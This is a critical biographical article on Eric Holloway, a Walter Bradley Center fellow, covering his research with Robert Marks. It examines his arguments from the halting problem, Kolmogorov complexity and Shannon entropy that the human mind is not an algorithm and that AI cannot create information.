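# Eric Holloway's career and his writing on artificial intelligence

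## Who is Eric Holloway, and how did he come to the Walter Bradley Center?

Eric Holloway is a computer engineer and United States Air Force captain who writes on the limits of artificial intelligence (AI). He has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Baylor University and is a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The Center is part of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life. Mainstream scientists reject that view. Since 2018 Holloway has written for the Center's online publication, Mind Matters News, where he argues that the human mind does things no algorithm can.

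There is little public information about Holloway's life. Most of it comes from the author notes at the end of his articles. These notes are three or four sentences long and list his positions and degrees, but almost never give dates.

### The Air Force and the turn to information theory

Holloway studied in the classically minded Torrey Honors Institute at Biola University, an evangelical university in southern California. He went on to a master's degree in computer science at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a military graduate school in Dayton, Ohio, and then to Baylor. This educational history comes from the introduction to Holloway's *An Artificial Controversy*, an undated guest post on the religion website Patheos.

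His master's work was on network security. In *Self Organized Multi Agent Swarms (SOMAS) for Network Security Control*, Holloway (2019) proposed protecting a computer network with a swarm of software agents that organize themselves to produce the overall behavior the network's managers want. He based the design on the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when only part of the situation is visible, and tested it in simulation. The work is ordinary computer science, and the abstract does not discuss intelligent design or the limits of algorithms.

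The thesis lists its author as Eric M. Holloway, who is almost certainly the same man, since the name, degree and school all match. The library's date of March 2019 looks like a mistake for 2009. The report number contains "09-02", and Holloway, Lamont and Peterson presented the same scheme at a symposium in Nashville in 2009, in *Network security using self organized multi agent swarms*. Gary Lamont was the thesis adviser.

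There is even less information about his military career. The author note under *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (Mind Matters, November 2018) describes him as a "current Captain" who served in the US and Afghanistan. The note under *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (Mind Matters, September 2024) gives the same rank without the word "current", so it is unclear whether he is still serving. Neither note gives his dates of service, unit, duties or any civilian employer.

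Holloway came to information theory through a religious question. In the Patheos post, he recalls that he was thinking of becoming an atheist when he came across William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and the leading theorist of intelligent design. Proponents of intelligent design hold that some features of living things are too intricate for natural selection to have produced. Dembski recast this argument in terms of probability. He argued that a very improbable pattern that also fits an independent description points to intelligence, and that no mixture of chance and mechanical law can create the kind of information such a pattern carries.

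Biologists reject intelligent design because natural selection, working on inherited variation, already explains complex structures, and because an unspecified designer could have produced any result, so the idea cannot be tested. In 2005 a federal judge ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* that intelligent design is not science and struck down a Pennsylvania school district's policy of presenting it in biology classes.

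Holloway knew that experts disagreed with Dembski, and he argued with several of them online, including the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit, the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computational biologist Joshua Swamidass. (The EricMH account on Peaceful Science, the forum Swamidass founded, is evidently Holloway's, since its profile repeats his 2018 author note word for word.) He writes that none of them gave him a precise reason why Dembski was wrong, and that he took up doctoral study partly to find one. He expected to find theorems that contradicted Dembski, but after two and a half years of studying information theory he had concluded that the established theorems supported Dembski.

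The post does not reproduce the critics' answers, so it gives only one side of the exchange. Even if Dembski's mathematics agrees with known theorems, that does not settle whether those theorems rule out evolution. A theorem that a closed process cannot gain information about some target does not obviously apply to organisms, because selection exposes them to their surroundings in every generation.

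### Robert J. Marks II and the Baylor doctorate

Holloway studied with Robert J. Marks II, who had made his name in electrical engineering long before he took up intelligent design. Marks's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a doctorate from Texas Tech in 1977, twenty-five years at the University of Washington and, since 2003, a distinguished professorship at Baylor. He was the first president of the Neural Networks Council of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in his field, and edited its journal on neural networks from 1992 to 1997. In 1991 he used neural networks to forecast demand for electricity, and within a few years dozens of large utilities were doing the same. He also worked on algorithms that track the placement of radioactive seeds in prostate cancer treatment.

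Marks's work on intelligent design brought him into conflict with his university, Baylor. In 2006 he hired Dembski as a part-time postdoctoral researcher, with $30,000 from a private foundation. Baylor had already had one quarrel over Dembski and intelligent design, which ended in 2000 when it disbanded the Michael Polanyi Center, and Marks kept the new appointment quiet. When administrators learned of it in December 2006, they ended the post and returned the unspent money.

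Marks also ran a website for what he called the Evolutionary Informatics Lab, which described his work with Dembski on information theory and simulated evolution. Baylor shut the site down in the summer of 2007, after Marks discussed the work on a podcast with Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute. Marks contested the decision and moved the site to a server outside the university. The 2008 film *Expelled*, which argues for intelligent design, covered the dispute. Marks kept his professorship throughout, and in 2009 he and Dembski published a paper in an IEEE journal in which they questioned whether Darwinian processes can create new genetic information.

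Holloway finished his master's work only around that time, so he came to Marks after the lab's quarrel with Baylor had ended. He had his doctorate by November 2018. He writes that he did it "with" Marks, which suggests that Marks supervised it, though neither the Patheos post nor the author notes name a supervisor or give the dissertation's title or date. They were working together by 2016, the year of their joint paper *High Dimensional Human Guided Machine Learning*. Its theme follows from the design argument as Holloway understands it. If intelligence can create information and computation cannot, then adding people to a computation should improve the result.

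### The book with Jonathan Bartlett

During the same years, Holloway worked with Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer who shares his interest in intelligent design. *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies* (Bartlett and Holloway, 2017), published by the Blyth Institute Press, collects the proceedings of a 2016 conference on methodological naturalism, the working rule that science explains events by natural causes only. Scientists can follow this rule without being atheists.

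Many earlier books had discussed whether science needs this rule. According to its publisher's description, *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies* also covers what would come after it: what would define science, what researchers would gain and lose, and how they would pursue the new lines of research. The first of its three parts deals with the rule itself. Holloway's author notes credit him with co-editing the book and mention no chapter by him. He and Bartlett also wrote on the theme in a seventeen-page article, *Nienaturalistyczne metodologie we współczesnej praktyce* ("non-naturalistic methodologies in contemporary practice"), published in 2016 in a Polish journal on the philosophy of origins.

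The partnership directly influenced his writing on AI. Bartlett first proposed modeling the human mind as a halting oracle, a hypothetical thing that can solve a problem no algorithm can. Holloway took up the idea in a November 4, 2018 essay for the website of the same project on alternatives to naturalism, and Mind Matters ran an adapted version that month.

### The Discovery Institute and its center for AI

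The Discovery Institute is the main organization behind intelligent design in the United States. It set up the Walter Bradley Center in 2018, with Marks as director, and held a launch event in Dallas the following year. Mind Matters' *Robert J. Marks* (2021), a podcast episode, includes some of his remarks from the event, which was about whether "smart" machines would take over people's jobs. A January 2026 biography still lists him as director (Marks 2026).

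The Center is named after Walter L. Bradley (1943–2025), an engineer who taught at Texas A&M and later at Baylor. He co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), which argued that chemistry alone could not explain the first living things and became a founding text of the design movement. According to a tribute in Mind Matters, he saw engineering as a way to restore people's dignity and lived openly as a Christian without preaching at colleagues. Marks and Dembski wrote his biography.

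The Center's stated purpose is to explain the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that human beings differ in kind from animals and machines. The Center therefore starts from the conclusion that machines cannot think as people do. This is useful to know when reading its fellows' arguments, though it does not make them wrong.

Holloway's Patheos post shows why an institute concerned with the origin of life might run a center on computing. Dembski's argument needs a cause that is neither chance nor mechanical law, and every computation is some combination of the two. If the human mind were only a computation, design theorists could no longer treat intelligence as a separate kind of cause. Arguing that minds are more than algorithms therefore also defends the design argument.

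Holloway was an associate fellow by November 2018, before the Dallas launch, so he was one of the Center's early members. By September 2024 he was a senior fellow. His author notes do not include the date of his promotion or who brought him in, but he most likely joined through his doctoral work with the Center's director. Bartlett has also been a regular there. He and Holloway joined Marks on the Center's podcasts in 2020 and 2021 as its "Brain Trust" to rank the year's events in AI.

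### Four ideas behind the argument

Holloway's argument about minds and machines uses four ideas from computer science and information theory. The oldest is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It is an imaginary device with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. A machine with three rules can move along a row of 0s and 1s, change each 0 to a 1 and each 1 to a 0, and stop at the first blank. With a longer table and enough time, such a machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Computer scientists generally take "algorithm" to mean whatever some Turing machine can do.

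The halting problem is the task of determining, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A program that counts down from ten clearly stops. A program that searches the whole numbers for an exception to Fermat's last theorem will run forever, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the program would halt and stopping if it would run forever. The contrary program, when given its own text, would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist. Holloway proposes that the human mind has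 some of the ability that Turing proved machines lack.

Shannon entropy is a measure of uncertainty, which the American engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For a source whose outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads none. In a piece for Mind Matters Holloway applies this measure to the data on which developers train an AI model, as part of an argument that AI cannot create information of its own.

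Entropy is a property of the source, so it cannot identify a single result as strange. Under a fair coin, a hundred heads in a row and a particular irregular run of a hundred heads and tails have the same probability, $2^{-100}$. They usually differ in Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. "Print H a hundred times" is a short program, but the shortest program for a typical irregular run is not much shorter than one that writes out the whole run. No algorithm can compute this length for every string. The obvious method is to run every shorter program and see which ones print the string, but some never halt, and no general test can identify them.

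Strings with short descriptions are rare because there are few short programs to produce them. At any given length, fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A highly compressible run of coin tosses is therefore evidence against a fair coin, even if nobody named the pattern in advance, and Holloway sees the same reasoning in Dembski's method for detecting design. The mathematics supports the first step of that method, which is to reject the fair coin. But a two-headed coin explains a hundred heads as well as a cheat does, so Dembski and Holloway must also exclude mechanical explanations before they can infer an intelligent cause. For that they rely on theorems about what chance and computation cannot do.

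## What did he research at Baylor with Robert Marks?

Holloway and Marks wrote two research papers together, one reporting an experiment (2016) and one proving a theorem (2018), and later a book chapter (2023). The experiment tested whether people could improve a machine-learning program's results, and they mostly made the results worse. The theorem limits what an algorithm can detect in computer programs that imitate evolution. For general readers, Holloway presented it as a limit on what computers can create, which is a much stronger claim.

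### Human-drawn features for a learning program

In *High Dimensional Human Guided Machine Learning*, Holloway and Marks investigated whether people could help with data that has too many variables to picture. People do well at some other problems that are hard for computers, such as finding short routes through a set of cities, and in 2011 players of a protein-folding game worked out the structure of a viral enzyme. To make the data possible to picture, Holloway and Marks showed each person only two variables at a time.

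The task was to sort records into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks. Holloway and Marks hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a scatterplot of about 100 records and drew rectangles around regions that seemed to belong to one class or the other. A progress bar showed how well the drawing sorted another 100 or so records, and the website accepted only drawings that got more than half of them right. This requirement was easy to meet, because the two classes were equally common and random rectangles would have passed about half the time.

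Holloway and Marks then scored each drawing on about 200 more records, counting only those that fell inside a rectangle. A drawing that classified 70% of these correctly got a weight of 0.7. Each drawing became one new variable, or "feature", whose value was the drawing's weight for records inside its rectangles and zero for records outside them. With 194 drawings, each record became a row of 194 numbers.

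Finally, they trained XGBoost, a popular program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained one version on the original variables and another on the human features, using 2,000 records for each, and compared the two on records that neither had seen. One of the five data sets, Madelon, is artificial. The others contain real records of car auctions (Carvana), real estate (Homesite), grant applications (Melbourne) and credit risks (Credit).

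| Data set | Test records | Accuracy on raw data | Accuracy on human features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon | 600 | 0.650 | 0.655 | +0.005 |
| Carvana | 2,230 | 0.521 | 0.481 | −0.040 |
| Homesite | 1,806 | 0.795 | 0.723 | −0.072 |
| Melbourne | 2,500 | 0.542 | 0.512 | −0.030 |
| Credit | 18,052 | 0.762 | 0.717 | −0.045 |

Holloway and Marks write that the human features did not outperform the raw data but were "comparable". That is generous, because the human features did better only on Madelon, by three records out of 600, which could easily be chance. On Carvana and Melbourne, neither version did much better than a coin toss, so their similar scores mean little, and on Carvana the human features did slightly worse than a coin toss. XGBoost learned something substantial on two real data sets, Homesite and Credit, and on both it did clearly better without the workers' help.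 On Homesite, the human features raised the error rate from 20.5% to 27.7%, about 130 extra mistakes in 1,806 records.

The comparison also favored the workers in one way. To make it fair, Holloway and Marks gave the raw-data version only the variables the workers had used: 7 of 32 for Carvana, 43 of 296 for Homesite and 9 of 250 for Melbourne. This is reasonable for comparing two treatments of the same information, but someone who wanted the best predictions would give XGBoost all the variables. The experiment does not show how much worse the human features would have done against that version.

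Holloway and Marks think the likely cause of the shortfall is "loss of information", because a rectangle discards detail. Two borrowers with very different debts look identical if they fall inside the same rectangle. The loss is severe under the formula they print, in which each feature takes only two values, zero and the drawing's weight. A decision tree can learn from such a feature only whether a record is inside or outside the rectangle, so the weighting makes no difference. The formula also leaves out which class the worker assigned to each rectangle. Holloway and Marks suggest looking for a way to keep the detail while using the drawings.

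The experiment does not isolate what the people contributed. To do that, Holloway and Marks would have needed a third version with rectangles drawn by a program, such as the set covering machine, which they mention and which produces similar models. If the human rectangles had beaten the program's, that would have been some evidence that people add something, even though both would have done worse than the raw data. Without that comparison, the results neither support nor refute Holloway's idea that human intelligence supplies information that computation cannot.

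### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

The 2018 paper depends on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s. A short program that prints a string is enough to prove that the string's complexity is low, but proving that it is high requires showing that no short program prints it. Chaitin showed that any fixed set of axioms can prove this only for complexities up to a certain size.

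The proof uses a hypothetical program that goes through all possible proofs from some set of axioms, shortest first, looking for one that shows a particular string has a complexity above 10,000 bits. If it finds one, it prints that string and stops. The program can be quite short, say 1,000 bits, because it needs only the axioms, a procedure for checking proofs and the target number.

If the search succeeded, the printed string would have a complexity above 10,000 bits, assuming that the axioms prove only true statements. But a 1,000-bit program would have printed it, so its complexity would be at most 1,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 10,000 bits. Yet almost every 20,000-bit string has a complexity that high.

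Targets of 1,100 bits and a million bits lead to the same contradiction. A target of a million bits makes the program only slightly longer, because a million takes 20 binary digits to write and 10,000 takes 14. The limit is therefore roughly the length of the search program, and stronger axioms can raise it but never remove it.

### What the theorem implies for evolving programs

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, and retains the ones that score best. Researchers in artificial life, who build computer models of living systems, have long wanted such a program to be open-ended, meaning that it never settles into a stable state. Some define this as only requiring the program to keep producing new things, while others want complexity to increase without limit. In practice the programs tend to reach a "novelty plateau", after which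 nothing new appears.

Holloway and Marks apply Chaitin's theorem to this problem in *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable* (2018). In outline, a population that keeps gaining things it did not already contain needs an ever longer description, so its Kolmogorov complexity must eventually pass every limit. An algorithm that detects unlimited novelty would have to confirm this, however high the limit. By Chaitin's theorem no algorithm can, so they conclude that the observation of unbounded novelty is "nonalgorithmic and, in this sense, unknowable".

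Kolmogorov complexity is an awkward measure of novelty because it is highest for random noise. A program that filled its population with random bits would score high. Holloway and Marks acknowledge this in a note and point to a refinement, the Kolmogorov sufficient statistic, which separates meaningful structure in data from noise.

Chaitin's theorem limits detection, so it does not rule out an algorithm that produces unlimited novelty. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is only a few lines long, but it will eventually print every 20,000-digit binary number, and nearly all of these have a complexity far above 10,000 bits. This does not contradict the theorem, because the program never picks out one of those numbers and stops. Specifying a particular number would also require stating how long to run the program, which takes about as many digits as the number itself.

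We can even prove that the complexity of the counting program's output has no upper limit. The program prints infinitely many different numbers, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so some of the numbers must need longer programs. The proof does not identify these numbers, and by Chaitin's theorem, no one can use a fixed set of axioms to identify more than a few of them. "Unknowable" is therefore accurate for the complexity of particular results, but too strong if it means that nobody can know that a program's output grows more complex without limit.

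Counting produces only a dull kind of novelty. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) studied a more interesting kind, using three measures that give random strings a low score. They found the same division between producing and detecting: an ordinary computable system can reach complex states over time, but finding those states involves problems no algorithm can solve.

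Part of their work is more favorable to Holloway. They conjecture that computability also limits how steadily complexity can grow under measures of this kind. Their example of strong open-ended evolution is a model by Chaitin that relies on a halting oracle to remove altered programs that would never stop. So it remains an open question whether an ordinary algorithm can keep producing structured novelty at a steady rate.

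Researchers can also avoid the problem by judging novelty from the point of view of a particular observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if the observer keeps finding its products new and can learn from them. They argue that the ingredients for AI systems that are open-ended to a human observer are now in place. Their definition does not require calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so Chaitin's theorem does not prevent researchers from testing a system against it over a limited period, though no such test can show that the novelty will last forever.

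### The king's invention machine

Holloway wrote a short tale to accompany the 2018 paper, *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?*, published in Mind Matters. In the tale, an inventor named Schmedrik offers a king a machine that will produce new inventions forever, for one quintillion bitcoin. Schmedrik admits that a fixed list of rules would miss some inventions, so his machine also uses randomness. The king's adviser, Previsio, replies that random combinations are mostly useless and that the machine must also select the good ones. Schmedrik answers that a fixed selector would allow only a narrow range of inventions, so his machine keeps improving its selector.

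Previsio's main argument then starts from the premise that every invention has a shortest possible recipe, which he calls its "angelic recipe". The length of this recipe corresponds to the invention's Kolmogorov complexity. If the machine has made 1,000 inventions, and each contains something that no other recipe supplies, a combined recipe for all of them must be at least 1,000 lines long. But if the machine's own shortest recipe is 100 lines long, 100 lines were enough to produce them all. Schmedrik accepts that this is a contradiction and goes back to his laboratory.

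For a machine without randomness, the argument is nearly right. "Run the machine until it has made 1,000 inventions" is a recipe of barely more than 100 lines, so the inventions cannot contain 1,000 lines of independent material. More generally, if a program of length $L$ bits runs for $t$ steps with no outside input, the complexity of its state is at most about

$$L + \log_2 t .$$

A million steps add only about 20 bits. A 1,000-bit program would need around $2^{1000}$ steps to reach a complexity of 2,000 bits, far more than any computer could ever carry out. The complexity is therefore limited in practice, although in principle it can still grow forever.

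However, Schmedrik's machine does use randomness, which Previsio's final argument ignores. To reproduce the 1,000 inventions, the king would need the 100 lines and a record of the machine's random choices. That record can be as long as necessary, so there is no contradiction.

Adding a selector does not restore it. A short program can toss a coin 1,000 times, read the results as a binary number, and keep the number only if it is prime. About one in 700 numbers of that size is prime, so by repeating this the program will soon collect a thousand primes. Each typically has a complexity of about 990 bits, and knowing the others reduces that by almost nothing, so the collection has a complexity of nearly a million bits.

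Previsio's proof measures novelty by counting lines of recipe, and by that measure a thousand primes are as new as anything could be. Holloway could fairly object that the primes are all the same kind of thing, while a real inventor comes up with new kinds. Some researchers in artificial life make a similar distinction between variation within a model and novelty that changes the model. To exclude the primes, Holloway would need a measure of new kinds and a proof that randomness and selection cannot increase it.

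The tale also changes the theorem's subject from what an algorithm can detect, which is the paper's topic, to what a machine can produce, which is the topic of Previsio's argument. Schmedrik mentions the difficulty of detection at the start, when he tells the king that nobody could watch the machine forever, but the rest of the tale does not depend on it.

In comments after the tale, Holloway connects the paper to "Basener's Ceiling", the idea that the performance of evolutionary programs has an upper limit even if the standard for success changes over time. It is named after the AI expert William Basener. In lay terms, Holloway says, "Computers can never originate, they only regurgitate." He thinks this explains why AI systems are useful only for very narrow problems, a description that fit the AI of 2018 far better than the general-purpose models that followed.

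He also says that his proof "shows that the human mind cannot be a computer program". Previsio is more careful, telling the king only that the limit would not apply to people if they are not machines. The theorem is about algorithms, so it cannot show by itself that people are anything else. Holloway also needs the premise that people can do something the theorem rules out for algorithms.

### The 2023 chapter and the list of joint work

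Marks's 2025 CV lists the third joint work, "Human Creativity Based on Naturalism Does Not Compute", as a 26-page chapter in *Minding the Brain*, a book he edited with Angus Menuge and Brian Krouse. In *Programmers* (2024), Mind Matters introduces an excerpt as an explanation of why the creative human mind is unlikely to be merely a product of animal evolution. Holloway and Marks later discussed the chapter on a podcast with Pat Flynn, focusing on the "information cost" of creativity, according to Mind Matters' *Can Evolutionary Processes Take Credit for Human Creativity?* (2025).

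The CV lists the 2016 paper, for a crowdsourcing conference in Austin, Texas, under abstracts. It lists the 2018 paper under book chapters because Springer published the proceedings of the conference in Zakopane, Poland, as a book. It lists no journal article with Holloway from 2014 onward. Marks published dozens of papers in those years, most of them on radar and radio equipment, so the work with Holloway was a small part of his output. Mainstream scientific publishers released the two conference papers, while the third work, a book chapter that makes the broadest claim of the three, came out with the Discovery Institute's own press.

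## Why does he think the human mind is not an algorithm?

Holloway's main argument starts from Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Holloway adds the premise that the human mind can solve some part of this halting problem that no algorithm can fully solve. If so, the mind is not an algorithm, and no computer program can be intelligent in the way people are. The reasoning is valid and Turing's theorem is beyond dispute, so the argument depends on whether people have this ability.

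### Full and partial halting oracles

In 1939, Turing introduced the oracle, a black box that supplies answers to a problem no algorithm can solve, as a way to study such problems. He did not specify how it works. In a 2014 paper, Jonathan Bartlett proposed using oracles to model how people solve problems. In his view, computers only derive theorems, while people seem able to devise new axioms. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding is not computational, and in *On Attempting to Model the Mathematical Mind* (2016) he discusses Turing's oracle machines as a possible way to model it.

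An obvious objection is that mathematicians cannot always tell whether a program will stop, which a true halting oracle would know at once. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can search for an exception and stop if it finds one, but for more than 250 years no mathematician could say whether it would stop.

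In his November 2018 essay, which Mind Matters ran in adapted form, Holloway replies that people could be *partial* halting oracles. If we delete one entry from the complete list of programs and their halting status, no algorithm can reproduce the rest, because a programmer could add the missing answer by hand and so have an algorithm for the full list. Holloway says the same holds if we delete infinitely many entries. That is true of some infinite deletions, but others leave only easy cases, such as programs without loops, which an ordinary algorithm can handle.

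The reply works as a defense, because a person who fails at some halting problems could still be a partial oracle. But that person could just as well be an algorithm, since every program that checks other programs for halting also succeeds on some and fails on others.

Holloway thinks an oracle would have visible effects. He imagines someone who, instead of writing a piece of software, describes the desired result and has a computer try every possible program until one produces it. Many of these programs never stop, so the computer must run them in turns, a few steps at a time, which is slow. An oracle could speed up the search by eliminating the programs that never stop. Holloway concludes that we can infer that an oracle is involved when that best explains how a computation performs.

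A full oracle would indeed make the search much faster. To find a program $n$ bits long, $n$ well-chosen questions would be enough, because each answer can settle one bit. But a fast search is weak evidence for a partial oracle, because an ordinary algorithm can also reject many hopeless candidates, such as those that return to an earlier state, and set a time limit for the rest.

Holloway takes up a subtler objection in *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem* (2021), a Mind Matters dialogue. A skeptic proposes a program that waits for a person to predict whether it will halt and then does the opposite, so the person must be wrong. Holloway answers with the standard result that even a machine with an oracle, an infinite table of the halting status of all ordinary programs, would fail on some programs that consult the table. Failing on a specially built program therefore does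 not prove that a person has no oracle.

In the same dialogue he admits that there are many halting problems he cannot solve. He also argues that an infinite table cannot exist in the physical world, so if people demonstrably had access to one, they would be in contact with "an infinite, non-physical realm".

### The program that must exist

Holloway makes the argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?*, a 2019 Mind Matters article. He begins by conceding that a program that reproduces a person's observable behavior must exist. As far as anyone knows, he reasons, the physical world is finite and discrete, so a finite string of symbols can describe everything a person ever does, and some program can print that string.

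The simplest version of this program just contains the whole record, like a video recording. Holloway calls this "regurgence". He argues that real intelligence would have to be a program much shorter than the behavior it produces. Not every string can be compressed this way, so it is an open question whether human behavior can. He complains that believers in AI can keep the question open forever by appealing to an undiscovered "algorithm of the gaps".

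He compares them to someone who insists that mathematicians may yet find a positive number $x$ for which $3 + x = 1$. Nobody has to check all the positive numbers, because subtracting 3 from both sides gives $x = -2$. Holloway hopes that the halting problem can rule out an algorithmic mind just as directly. But the equation can be solved without further evidence, whereas Turing's theorem only limits algorithms, so Holloway also needs evidence that people exceed that limit.

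He answers the objection that nobody could detect a halting oracle by arguing that enough tests could make any other explanation as improbable as we like. Suppose a person correctly identified which of the roughly one billion 30-bit programs halt. A short algorithm could do the same if it included the number that halt, which takes about 30 bits to write. It would run all the programs in turns until that many had halted, and the rest would have to run forever. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but an algorithm with a table of a billion answers would respond at once. Tests can therefore exclude only algorithms that are too small or too slow.

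Holloway also suggests showing that a single mind's possible actions would require a program too large for the universe to store. This would be very hard to prove because Chaitin's theorem, which he used in his 2018 paper with Marks, limits how much complexity can be proved from a given set of axioms. For the axioms mathematicians use, that limit is tiny compared with the universe's storage.

### The debate at Peaceful Science

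Holloway had already tried out the argument on the Peaceful Science forum in September 2018. In the thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Joshua Swamidass, the forum's founder, used a version of Turing's contrary program to argue that halting oracles are logically impossible.

Holloway replied that this shows only that no Turing machine can be a halting oracle. To rule out oracles altogether, Swamidass would need what Holloway called the "Total Turing Premise", the claim that Turing machines can carry out every possible process. He said that if someone had proved this premise, he would concede that intelligent design was false.

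Holloway was right about the logic. Swamidass assumes in his proof that the checker is a computable function, and the contradiction refutes that assumption. The participant BruceS made a similar point in *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, noting that Turing himself invented oracles and that mathematicians reason about them consistently. In *Is God a Halting Oracle?*, Swamidass partly conceded, saying that God might be a halting oracle because no program could call God as a subroutine.

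Swamidass had the stronger argument about the evidence. He said there was nothing to show that human intelligence is a halting oracle. Holloway answered that he was "just arguing by definition" and defined intelligence as whatever can create, from scratch, complex specified information, which is Dembski's term for the kind of pattern he takes as a sign of design. Swamidass then asked how Holloway knew that people had any intelligence in this sense, which a definition cannot settle.

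Holloway's evidence was that programmers write a lot of code that reliably halts, although nobody can write a program to do the same. He repeated this in the 2019 article, adding that nobody had completely automated programming. Swamidass replied that programmers often fail and that software, like programmers, can check imperfectly whether code halts.

Another, simpler explanation for the programmers' success is that they choose which programs to write. Anyone can see that a loop counting down from ten will stop, but Turing's theorem is about a checker that must handle every program it receives. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this distinction in a debate about controlling superintelligent machines. It points out that people routinely predict some effects of a specific piece of code, and that they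 can write code in ways that make it easier to verify.

One participant joked that his dog was a partial halting oracle, because it ran less hard after a ball thrown uphill, knowing that the ball would stop. Holloway's definition excludes the dog, since a partial oracle must solve a set of problems that no algorithm can fully solve. But he then has to show that programmers can solve such a set, and their success with programs they wrote themselves does not show that.

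Holloway's other evidence comes from a law that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1984. Levin proved that no combination of computation and randomness can be expected to increase the mutual information of two strings, which is roughly the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. Holloway takes this to mean that no program can discover mathematics or invent devices that were not already implicit in its code. He finds it hard to believe that all human discoveries were implicit in people's brains or surroundings, so he concludes that the mind must have some other source of information.

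A forum member objected that copying seems to create mutual information all the time, since a copy shares nearly everything with its original. Holloway later answered that the copying process must itself contain the information in the original. This is correct, but it also means a learner can acquire information without breaking the law. A photocopier gets its information from the page, people get theirs from teachers, experiments and earlier discoveries, and a program can get new information from a camera. To use the law to argue that the mind is not an algorithm, Holloway would have to show that human inventions contain more information than their inventors took in, and nobody knows how to measure that.

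Holloway suspected that the environment contained too little information to explain what organisms learn from it, but he acknowledged that the point deserved "more than just a handwave".

### Winston Ewert's algorithmic mind

Like Holloway, Winston Ewert studied with Marks at Baylor and supports intelligent design, but he thinks human problem-solving is probably an algorithm. He set out this view in a chapter of *Minding the Brain*, which also contains Holloway and Marks's chapter on creativity, and in the ID the Future podcast episode *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026). His claim covers only the ability to answer questions. He doubts that computation can explain conscious experience, such as what it feels like to be cold or to taste chocolate.

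Ewert notes that many such questions can be restated as halting problems. A program that searches for a proof will halt only if there is one. People can answer some of these questions and not others, so he calls people "partial halting detectors". This is close to Holloway's starting point, but Ewert sees these limits as a sign that people are running a very sophisticated algorithm. He thinks those who disagree tend to compare people with today's programs, when they should compare them with every program that could exist. A programmer can always extend a halting checker by adding another pattern for it to recognize.

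His example is the busy beaver game, in which players look for the largest number that a program of a given length can produce before it stops. People have found the answer for some very short programs, but they get stuck as the programs grow longer. Ewert says he would expect this if people were reaching the limits of their own algorithm.

Both men can explain partial success, but Ewert does so without an oracle. If people can prove from agreed axioms that a program halts or runs forever, an algorithm that works through all possible proofs will eventually find that proof too. To do better than every such algorithm, people would have to keep finding new, true axioms in a way that no algorithm could match. Bartlett's remark about axioms suggests that people do this, but nobody has shown that they do. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, states that no argument that thought is non-computable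 has won general acceptance.

Ewert still concludes that people had a designer. He argues that an algorithm can only build something less sophisticated than itself, because it cannot verify that a halting checker as powerful as itself is correct. He infers that something more intelligent must have made people, and that the chain of designers must end in an intelligence that is not an algorithm. This argument confuses building with verifying. A simple program can list every possible program, including ones far more capable than itself, and an AI developer can keep a system because it performs well in tests, without proof that it is always right.

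### Can AI create its own information?

Holloway makes a separate argument from Shannon entropy, the measure of uncertainty about a random source. Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, uses $D$ for the data on which developers train an AI model, $T$ for the training procedure and $G$ for the procedure by which the model generates new data. Applying a fixed function to a random variable can never increase its entropy, so

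$$H(G(T(D))) \le H(T(D)) \le H(D).$$

He concludes that AI never creates new information and remains "forever indebted to human content creators".

A small example shows why the inequality holds. Suppose there are eight possible datasets, each with probability 1/8. Their entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If training turns each dataset into a different model, the eight models are also equally likely and the entropy is still 3 bits. If each model comes from two datasets, there are only four models, each with probability 1/4, and the entropy falls to 2 bits. The entropy never rises above 3 bits because a fixed procedure can't turn one dataset into two different models, though it can turn two datasets into the same model.

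In practice, training and generation are usually not fixed. Developers start a model with random numbers and shuffle its training data, and the model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose that the procedure in the example also depends on three fair coin tosses. There are now 64 equally likely combinations of dataset and tosses. If each leads to a different output, the entropy of the output is 6 bits, twice that of the data. With a random seed $S$ that is independent of the data, the limit becomes

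$$H(\text{output}) \le H(D) + H(S).$$

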